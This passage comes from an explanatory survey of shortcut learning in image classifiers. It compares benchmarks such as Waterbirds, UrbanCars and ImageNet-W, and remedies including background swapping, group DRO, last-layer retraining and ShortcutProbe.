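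The preference also depends on the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues found that models trained on medical images relied more on colour, and models trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiments with artificial images, models favoured shape over texture when both predicted the label. Together, these results are hard to reconcile with a fixed preference for texture in convolutional networks.

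### Convolutional networks and transformers

Recent comparisons disagree about which designs are more prone to shortcuts. In Burgert and colleagues' tests, vision transformers and newer convolutional networks such as ConvNeXt tended to depend less on local shape than the basic ResNet-50, but several other convolutional networks, including EfficientNet and MobileNet, still depended on it heavily. Most of the models also had their own training recipes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of design.

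Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, trained different network designs on images with added marks whose position and brightness depended on the class. They then tested the networks on images with and without the marks. Convolutional networks trained at low learning rates were less likely to depend entirely on the marks. Vision transformers, especially those without positional encodings, made almost no use of the images' real content.

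A transformer without position codes receives its patches as an unordered collection, which makes an object's shape hard to reconstruct but leaves a bright mark easy to detect. In Hermann and colleagues' terms, removing the codes lowers the availability of the core feature. Standard transformers have position codes, and large ones learn from far more varied pictures, so the result without codes is weak evidence of how they treat ordinary backgrounds. In Bersch and colleagues' tests with mismatched backgrounds, accuracy fell in both transformers and convolutional networks.

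### Data or training method

In *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), Moayeri and colleagues conclude that a model's biases depend far more on what it is trained on than on how it is trained. They ranked the photographs in each ImageNet class by how strongly they showed the class's known spurious features. They measured a model's bias for a class as its accuracy on the highest-ranked photographs minus its accuracy on the lowest-ranked. Across 89 varied models, the same classes tended to have large biases.

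Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, conclude that the training method has a substantial effect. They compared three transformers of the same design. One learned from labels. The other two first learned without labels, one with DINO, which trains one copy of a network to match another, and the other with MAE, which trains a network to fill in hidden parts of a picture.

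Their method deletes one of a picture's 196 patches at a time and records how much the probability of the correct class falls. A transformer can simply leave a patch out, so there is no grey square to confuse it. The main score is

largest fall from a patch outside the object's box / largest fall from a patch inside it.

If deleting the most influential patch of the object lowers the probability by 0.4, and deleting that of the background lowers it by 0.2, the score is 0.5. A score above 1 means some patch outside the box mattered more than any patch inside. The table gives average scores on ImageNet's validation photographs, excluding those where the box filled nearly the whole picture. The three classes come from the photographs that all the models classified correctly.

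| | Labels only | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that all three models got right | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Photographs that at least one model got wrong | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| "Space bar" | 4.99 | 3.69 | 2.56 |
| "Puck" | 3.84 | 3.26 | 3.09 |
| "Ping-pong ball" | 3.35 | 4.83 | 3.18 |

On the photographs that all three models got right, DINO's average score was about half that of the others. The difference was much smaller on the harder photographs. The comparison used only one model for each method, so other details of training could explain some of the variation.

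The score probably understates reliance on large, uniform backgrounds. If a dining table fills 100 patches, deleting one removes almost nothing. A patch outside the box also isn't always spurious, since the classes with the highest scores included "lakeside" and "alp", which name a setting rather than an object. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the boxes are only a proxy for core features and that they have not checked the score against known cases of spurious reliance.

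The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to because the studies measured different things. Suppose one model has biases of 30, 20 and 10 points for three classes, and another has biases of 15, 10 and 5. The biases correlate perfectly across classes, but the second model is half as biased. Moayeri's correlation across classes would point to the data as the source of the bias, and a comparison of averages like Kang's would point to the training method.

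Kang and colleagues' results fit this reading. "Space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball" had the three highest scores in all three models, and DINO, which did best on average, did worst on ping-pong balls. The researchers looked through several hundred high-scoring photographs and found objects that filled a single patch, people playing the relevant sport, inconsistent boxes and classes that look nearly the same. Most of these problems are in the photographs and labels that all three models learned from.

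The 89 models in Moayeri's study differed in many ways, but they all had to predict ImageNet's labels. A training method that directly discouraged reliance on the background might change the order of the classes as well as the average.

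## Changing the data or the training to reduce reliance on incidental cues

Engineers can reduce a network's reliance on an incidental cue by changing the photographs it learns from or the way it learns from them. These methods differ in how much engineers must know about the cue. For example, engineers must suspect that a network relies on arms to recognize dumbbells before they would think to collect photographs of dumbbells without arms. Some other methods also require a record of the cue in each photograph, and a few require no information about the cue.

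### The four groups in Waterbirds

Researchers often compare these methods on Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues made by pasting birds onto land or water backgrounds. The table shows the number of training pictures for each combination of bird type and background, according to *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*.

| | Land background | Water background |
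|---|---|---|
| **Land bird** | 3,498 | 184 |
| **Water bird** | 56 | 1,057 |

In the training set, 95% of the pictures of each kind of bird have the matching background. In the test set, half the birds of each kind are on land and half on water.

### Adding counterexamples

The most direct remedy is to collect photographs that break the correlation, as Selvaraju and colleagues did with pictures of female doctors and male nurses. In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) measured how the number of counterexamples affects accuracy. They trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on several versions of Waterbirds that had the same number of pictures but different shares of birds on the wrong background.

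| Share of birds on the wrong background in training | Water birds on land | Water birds on water | Land birds on water | Land birds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22% | 94% | 34% | 99% |
| 5% | 46% | 91% | 78% | 99% |
| 25% | 74% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 50% | 84% | 83% | 98% | 98% |

The first counterexamples helped most per picture. Including about 55 pictures of water birds on land (5%) raised accuracy on that group by 24 percentage points, while the next 220 or so raised it by another 28. As the share of these pictures rose to 50%, accuracy on water birds over water fell from 94% to 83%, presumably because water no longer helped the network identify them.

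Even without counterexamples, the network recognised 22% of the water birds on land. A rule based only on the background would have recognised none, so the network had learned something about the birds themselves.

Counterexamples can be hard to find, and each additional two-valued cue doubles the number of combinations each class must have pictures of. With five such cues, each class needs pictures of 32 combinations.

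### Swapping backgrounds automatically

Engineers can also make counterexamples from pictures they already have. Xiao and colleagues nearly eliminated the background gap by training on objects pasted onto random backgrounds, but this requires separating every object from its surroundings. In *Automated Background Swapping*, Cesar Roder and Kajetan Schweighofer reduce this work with AutoBackSwap, a method that uses a few hundred examples to learn how to separate objects from their backgrounds.

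For Waterbirds, an annotator divided each of 287 training pictures into a grid of 16 by 16 squares and marked the squares that contained part of the bird. This took a little over four hours. The researchers then trained a small convolutional network to predict the marks for the rest of the training set.

The program makes two masks for each picture. It uses a strict mask to cut out the bird, so that little background comes with it, and a more generous mask to erase the bird from the background, so that no piece of it remains. Another network fills the hole. If m_i is the strict mask for picture x_i, b_j is the filled background of picture j, and g is a random rotation, shift and change of size, the new training picture is

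g·(m_i ⊙ x_i) + (1 − g·m_i) ⊙ b_j.

Because the background comes from a different picture, the link between object and background breaks.

The program chooses a class at random and then takes a background from a picture in that class, so nobody has to record which background each picture has. Half the backgrounds come from pictures of land birds, 95% of which have land backgrounds, and half from pictures of water birds, 95% of which have water backgrounds. Each bird therefore appears on land about half the time.

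Roder and Schweighofer trained a ResNet-50 on all of Waterbirds, and again after removing every mismatched picture.

| Training method | All pictures: worst group | All pictures: average | No mismatched pictures: worst group | No mismatched pictures: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.9% | 93.6% | 33.4% | 68.4% |
| Heavier augmentation | 74.3% | 87.4% | 15.9% | 61.5% |
| Earlier swapping method, with exact outlines of every bird | 85.7% | 95.7% | 79.1% | 91.4% |
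| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 95.0% | 92.2% | 95.1% |

AutoBackSwap did almost as well without mismatched pictures as with them, because it makes its own. A vision transformer gave similar results, with worst-group accuracies of 90.8% and 89.8%. Without mismatched pictures, heavier augmentation that included CutMix gave worse results, much as it did for objects in the corners of pictures in Fatima and colleagues' tests.

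The researchers also tested AutoBackSwap on two other benchmarks of computer-generated pictures. Spawrious shows four dog breeds in six settings and comes in six versions. AutoBackSwap had the highest worst-group accuracy of the trained methods in four versions, but in the easiest version it was no better than ordinary training (88.9% against 89.1%). Spurious Vehicles, which the researchers created, shows four types of vehicle in four settings. On this benchmark, AutoBackSwap raised worst-group accuracy from 9.5% to 87.2%.

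The quality of the filled background mattered little, as filling the hole with the picture's average colour scored only about two points lower than realistic filling. Marking too few squares as bird did much more harm than marking too many, probably because unmarked pieces of the bird stay in the background and then appear next to another bird.

These results don't show whether the method lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs. Average accuracy on Waterbirds did not fall, but half the test birds are on the wrong background, so ignoring the background raises the average. Waterbirds pictures are also made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, so the new training pictures resemble the test pictures more than they resemble natural photographs. The network that Xiao and colleagues trained only on pasted objects did worse on the original photographs than an ordinary network. AutoBackSwap also cannot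 reduce reliance on a cue that is part of the object, such as its texture, and may put objects in implausible places.

### Group distributionally robust optimisation

If engineers have recorded the background of every training picture, they can change the loss instead of the pictures. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all pictures. Sagawa and colleagues' method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss:

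min over θ of [ max over groups g of E[ loss(θ; x, y) | g ] ],

where θ stands for the network's parameters and the expectation is the average over the pictures in group g.

Suppose the average loss on Waterbirds is 1.2 for water birds on land, 0.5 for land birds on water and 0.1 for each matching group. The average over all training pictures is then about 0.13. Halving the loss for water birds on land lowers that average by only 0.007, because the group has just 56 pictures, but it halves the largest group loss. In practice, the program keeps a weight for each group and increases that weight while the group's loss is high.

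A large network can undermine the method by memorising the 56 pictures. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so even the highest group loss leaves almost nothing to correct. Sagawa and colleagues therefore stress regularisation, techniques that stop a network from fitting its training pictures too closely.

In Roder and Schweighofer's comparison, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 82.2%. But when they removed the mismatched pictures, it scored 27.6%, below ordinary training, because it can only reweight groups that exist. Group DRO also requires a label for the cue in every training picture, so someone has to decide which cue to label.

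### Retraining only the last layer

Polina Kirichenko and colleagues proposed a cheaper method in 2023, called deep feature reweighting. Its premise is that an ordinary network often learns good core features but gives them too little weight. Let h(x) be the list of responses just before the class scores and W the weights of the last layer. The method leaves h unchanged and finds a new W that minimises

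average of loss(W · h(x), y)

over a separate set of pictures with equal numbers from every group. In that set, the background says nothing about the bird, so a last layer that relies on it gains nothing.

Le and colleagues found that this raised ResNet-18's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 46% to 82%, and a vision transformer's from 66% to 86%. They also tested it on ISIC, a collection of skin lesion photographs in which coloured patches appear only next to benign lesions. ResNet-18's accuracy on cancers with an added patch rose from 37% to 71%, but its average accuracy fell from 85% to 79%.

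To find out whether the method removes the background features, they computed a heat map for each neuron in the layer before the class scores. They then measured what share of the highlighted area lay in the background:

s_i = average over pictures of (highlighted area in the background / highlighted area).

If a neuron's map highlights 50 squares of a picture and 20 of them are background, that picture contributes 0.4. The average over neurons fell only slightly on Waterbirds, from 0.45 to 0.42. The new last layer evidently combines much the same features differently, rather than selecting only the neurons that respond to birds.

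Removing features from earlier layers can also remove useful information. When Le and colleagues pruned the connections that encoded the coloured patches, accuracy on cancers without patches fell from 57% to about 49%, so some of those connections must also have carried information about the cancer.

The method should fail if the network never learned good core features. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) describes two contrasting cases in which he retrained the last layer on pictures whose cues he had randomised.

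| | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained | All layers retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds with an added watermark, network pretrained on ImageNet | 66.5% | 95.7% | 98.2% |
| Cats and dogs with four added marks, network trained from scratch | 0.0% | 19.0% | 71.3% |

The figures are worst-group accuracies. In the second case, retraining all the layers worked fairly well, so the pictures contained enough information to tell many of the cats from the dogs, but the frozen features had lost that information or never captured it. The two cases differ in pretraining, but also in their pictures and number of cues, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining.

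Last-layer retraining also needs counterexamples. In Roder and Schweighofer's test without mismatched birds, it scored 15.1% in its worst group.

### Muting features with 100 labelled pictures

Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, leave even the last layer unchanged. A single neuron often responds to both core and spurious features, so switching it off would remove both. They first use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a list of neuron responses as a longer list in which most entries are close to zero, and then reconstructs the original. If v is the original list, v̂ the reconstruction and u the longer list, the autoencoder learns by minimising the average of

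‖v − v̂‖² + λ · Σ_j |u_j|.

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second encourages the autoencoder to use few entries for each picture, so each entry is more likely to stand for one property.

The researchers measure how strongly each entry correlates with the presence of the cue in the labelled pictures. They set the 1% of entries with the strongest correlation to zero, reconstruct the neuron responses and pass these to the original last layer. The table gives worst-group accuracy with 25 labelled pictures from each of the four groups.

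| Dataset and network | Ordinary training | Last-layer retraining | Muted entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 67.9% | 78.4% | 83.3% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 58.4% | 41.2% |
| ISIC, ResNet-50 | 33.5% | 20.6% | 74.9% |
| ISIC, AlexNet | 38.6% | 47.0% | 52.8% |

Muting's advantage was clearest on ISIC with ResNet-50, where last-layer retraining needed 200 pictures per group to reach a similar accuracy (73.0%). Muting can also work with labelled pictures from only one class, which matters in medicine if doctors have no example of a cancer next to a patch. On Waterbirds, ResNet-50 still reached 81.8% with labelled pictures of only one kind of bird.

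Each test group had only 100 pictures, so the uncertainty is about four points and the five-point advantage on Waterbirds is weak evidence. The AlexNet results suggest that the method depends on how well the autoencoder separates the cue from the object.

### Methods without labels for the cue

If nobody has recorded the cue, the network's mistakes may reveal it. The method Just Train Twice trains a network, then trains again with extra weight on the training pictures the network got wrong. On Waterbirds, a network that relies on the background will probably make most of its mistakes on birds on mismatched backgrounds. But mistakes can have other causes, such as wrong labels or blurred pictures.

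In *ShortcutProbe*, Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) look for what wrongly classified pictures have in common with correctly classified ones, using pictures that the network did not train on. For example, they take water birds that the network classified correctly and land birds that it classified as water birds. Something in both sets led to the same answer, and since the birds belong to different classes, it is probably not a core feature.

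The program searches for this shared part among the network's features. Let v be the list of responses before the last layer and A a table whose K columns define a set of directions. The part of v that lies along those directions is

P_A·v = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ·v.

For example, if v is 1 for "bird's beak" and 4 for "water", and A contains only the water direction, then P_A·v is 0 for the beak and 4 for the water. The program adjusts A until the last layer gives the same answer from P_A·v as from v, with a penalty if P_A·v differs too much from v.

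It then retrains the last layer to minimise

λ · (loss on the full features) / (loss on the shared part).

If these losses are 0.2 and 0.5, the ratio is 0.4. If retraining raises the second loss to 2 and leaves the first unchanged, the ratio falls to 0.1. The program therefore rewards a last layer that classifies the pictures correctly but can no longer do so from the shared part.

ShortcutProbe raised worst-group accuracy from 80.3% to 90.8% on Waterbirds and from 45.6% to 83.4% on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour is correlated with gender. Zheng and colleagues compared it with a form of last-layer retraining that used class labels but no cue labels. That method was indistinguishable from ShortcutProbe on Waterbirds, at 90.3%, but clearly worse on CelebA, at 72.2%.

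Some of the improvement may not come from finding the shortcut, since the method still helped on a set of chest X-rays when the researchers chose A at random. Retraining on both correctly and wrongly classified pictures could by itself give the rare groups more influence. Using held-out pictures is also important. When Zheng and colleagues used training pictures instead, Waterbirds accuracy hardly improved, because the network had made too few mistakes on them.

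No method can find spurious cues from the training data without further assumptions. Alavi cites a proof that two causal explanations can fit the same data but differ on which feature is stable. Similarly, more than one rule fitted the photographs in which every dumbbell appeared with an arm.

### Several cues at once

Waterbirds has one known cue, but ordinary photographs can have several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) points out that ImageNet's "volleyball" class has both a typical background and objects that often accompany the ball. The paper introduces a dataset called UrbanCars to study such cases. Each image shows a car in the centre of a background with another object on the right, and the task is to separate "urban" cars, such as sedans, from "country" cars, such as trucks. The backgrounds include alleys and forest roads, and the objects include fire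 hydrants and cows.

The background and the object each match the car in 95% of the training pictures, independently of each other, so neither matches in 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of them. The supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* reports 8,000 training pictures, which puts about 20 in this group.

Li and colleagues found that methods for reducing reliance on one cue often increased reliance on the other. To counter this, they propose a last-layer ensemble, which trains several last layers on the same features. One layer is trained on unaltered pictures, and each of the others on pictures altered to disrupt one cue. They report that the method reduces reliance on several cues at once. It needs no labels for individual pictures, but the engineer has to list the types of cue in advance.

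Alavi explains the game with a simple model in which the class score is the sum of contributions from the object and each cue, and the answer is correct when the total is positive. Suppose the car contributes 2 towards the correct answer, the background adds or subtracts 3, and the companion object adds or subtracts 2.5.

| Background | Companion object | Total with both cues | Total after removing reliance on the background |
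|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Wrong | Matches | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Matches | Wrong | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −3.5 | −0.5 |

Removing reliance on the background improves the worst total from −3.5 to −0.5. But the network now misclassifies cars with a wrong companion object on a matching background, because the background no longer offsets the companion object's contribution, which has not changed. A fall in one group's accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the network relies more on the remaining cue than it did before.

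Real networks showed the same pattern. On Waterbirds with an added watermark, randomising the background lowered accuracy on birds with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomising the watermark lowered accuracy on birds with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Worst-group accuracy rose in each case and was highest when Alavi randomised both the background and the watermark.

Some cues may also be harder to correct than others. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), which corrects cues inside trained networks, reports that its correction worked slightly better for backgrounds than for companion objects on UrbanCars. It attributes this difference to the objects interacting more closely with the features of the nearby car.

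Alavi's own method, PEEL, tries many edits on each picture, such as replacing the background or removing a watermark. It keeps the edits that change the network's scores more than harmless edits do, checks a sample of the results for damage to the object, and retrains the network on the edited pictures. A later version uses language and image models to suggest edits based on the network's mistakes. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the main methods in his tests.

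| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | Spawrious, hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.1% | 20.0% | 34.1% |
| ShortcutProbe | 85.6% | 88.5% | 32.7% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 80.5% | 40.2% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.2% | 86.9% | 44.1% |
| PEEL, exact edits | 94.0% | 94.1% | – |
| PEEL, generated edits | 80.0% | 72.0% | 46.5% |

No method is best everywhere. ShortcutProbe did well on UrbanCars without any cue labels but did no better than ordinary training on Spawrious. PEEL's best results used exact edits, which are possible because the datasets' makers had assembled the pictures from separate parts. With ordinary photographs, an engineer would have to use generated edits. On the benchmarks where Alavi could check these, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the background.

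Edits that damage the object can also lower accuracy. When the watermark was left in place and 5% of the accepted edits showed the wrong bird, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

### Training against small pixel changes

Xiao and colleagues found that adversarial training, which prepares a network for the worst small change to each picture, did not protect against misleading backgrounds. Fatima and colleagues cite work in which it made networks rely more on spurious features.

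For example, suppose the core feature has a size of 1 and always has the correct sign, while the background feature has a size of 3 and has the correct sign 90% of the time. An adversary that can change each feature by 1.5 can reverse the sign of the core feature in every picture, but never the sign of the background feature. The best defence is then to rely on the background, which gives 90% accuracy.

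The result depends on how much the adversary may change. With a limit of 0.5, neither feature can change sign, and the core feature alone still gives 100% accuracy. Adversarial training therefore doesn't have to increase reliance on the background, but there is no reason to expect it to reduce that reliance unless the adversary is allowed to swap one background for another.

### Accuracy lost with the cue

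Removing a useful cue usually lowers accuracy on pictures where the cue gave the right answer. In the earlier dumbbell example, switching the network from relying on arms to using shape alone would correct its answers on 80 dumbbells without arms but introduce errors on 180 dumbbells with arms.

According to Alavi, Fereshte Khani and Percy Liang showed in 2021 that removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy and affect some groups much more than others. Their proof concerns regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, but the dumbbell example and Le and colleagues' water birds show the same effect in classification. Alavi's network for cats and dogs is a more extreme case. With ordinary training, it reached 99.2% accuracy on pictures like those it was trained on, but the animals alone were enough for only about 73%.

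Engineers can limit the loss by removing fewer cues. In Alavi's model, every group is safe as long as the object's contribution is greater than the sum of the remaining cues. If the object contributes 4 and the cues contribute 3, 2 and 1, removing the largest cue is enough, because 4 is greater than 2 + 1. This requires knowing the cues and their strengths, and a cue may be stronger than expected in new pictures where it is larger or clearer.

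### What Waterbirds results predict

Even with ordinary training, ResNet-50's published worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds varies considerably. It was 63% in Le and colleagues' study, 67.9% in Ahsan and colleagues', 74.9% in Roder and Schweighofer's and 80.3% in Zheng and colleagues'. This spread is larger than many of the differences between remedies, so it makes little sense to rank methods by scores from different papers.

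Waterbirds also tests reliance on a cue that researchers already know about, so they can tune their methods to it. ImageNet-W, which Li and colleagues introduced alongside UrbanCars, tests reliance on a cue that arose unintentionally. Many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, often the name of a carton factory, but none of the validation pictures of cartons do. When Li and colleagues added a similar watermark to every ImageNet validation picture, ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%.

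Part of that drop could come from the watermark covering the object, but that cannot explain why ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose from 48% to 88%. A network trained on repainted pictures to make texture less useful gained 52 points on cartons, compared with ResNet-50's 40. This is consistent with the idea that reducing reliance on one cue can increase reliance on another, although the network's overall accuracy fell by less than ResNet-50's.

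Some evidence suggests that the remedies also work on natural photographs. On NICO, which tests classifiers on animals in settings absent from their class's training images, ShortcutProbe raised a ResNet-18's average accuracy from 75.9% to 90.5%. However, accuracy on NICO doesn't show which cue the network stopped using, and an average can hide a poor result for one combination of animal and setting.

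### Whether large-scale pretraining is enough

A network trained on billions of varied images might have little need for these methods. Roder and Schweighofer tested three large models, CLIP, SAM 3 and Qwen3-VL-Thinking, without training them on the benchmarks. SAM 3 outlines named objects, so its prediction was the class for which it outlined the largest area. They instructed Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a multimodal language model, to ignore the background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

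| Model | Waterbirds | Spawrious, hardest version |
|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 38.0% | 64.0% |
| CLIP | 31.5% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking | 70.6% | 73.8% |
| AutoBackSwap, trained on the benchmark | 92.2–93.0% | 64.3% |

CLIP and Qwen3-VL did better than AutoBackSwap on the dogs but much worse on the birds. The researchers suggest that dogs are common in the pretraining images and that their breeds have no strong link to particular backgrounds, whereas water birds usually appear near water. Qwen3-VL's accuracy on Waterbirds dropped considerably without the instruction to ignore the background.

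Reliance on the background may not be the only cause of the poor Waterbirds scores. A model trained on captions could reasonably interpret "waterbird" as a bird on the water, which is not how the dataset uses the word. CLIP's average accuracy was only 60%, so it may have been poor at distinguishing the categories themselves. The three models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones might do better.

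Very large collections can contain the same correlations as small ones. Li and colleagues found watermarks on pictures of cartons in LAION, a collection of up to two billion captioned pictures used to train some versions of CLIP. Adding a watermark raised those versions' accuracy on cartons by 12 to 16 percentage points. The validation set has only 50 pictures of cartons, so this gain amounts to six to eight pictures. However, versions of CLIP also showed a decline similar to that of other models on Bersch and colleagues' mismatched backgrounds.

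Pretraining followed by ordinary training on a biased dataset is not enough either. All the ResNet-50 networks with worst-group accuracies of 63% to 80% on Waterbirds had first trained on ImageNet. Alavi also fine-tuned a CLIP vision transformer on the birds with watermarks, and randomising one cue still lowered accuracy on pictures in which the other cue was misleading. But pretraining can provide good core features, which may be why retraining a single layer was enough to raise his ResNet-50's accuracy from 66.5% to 95.7%.
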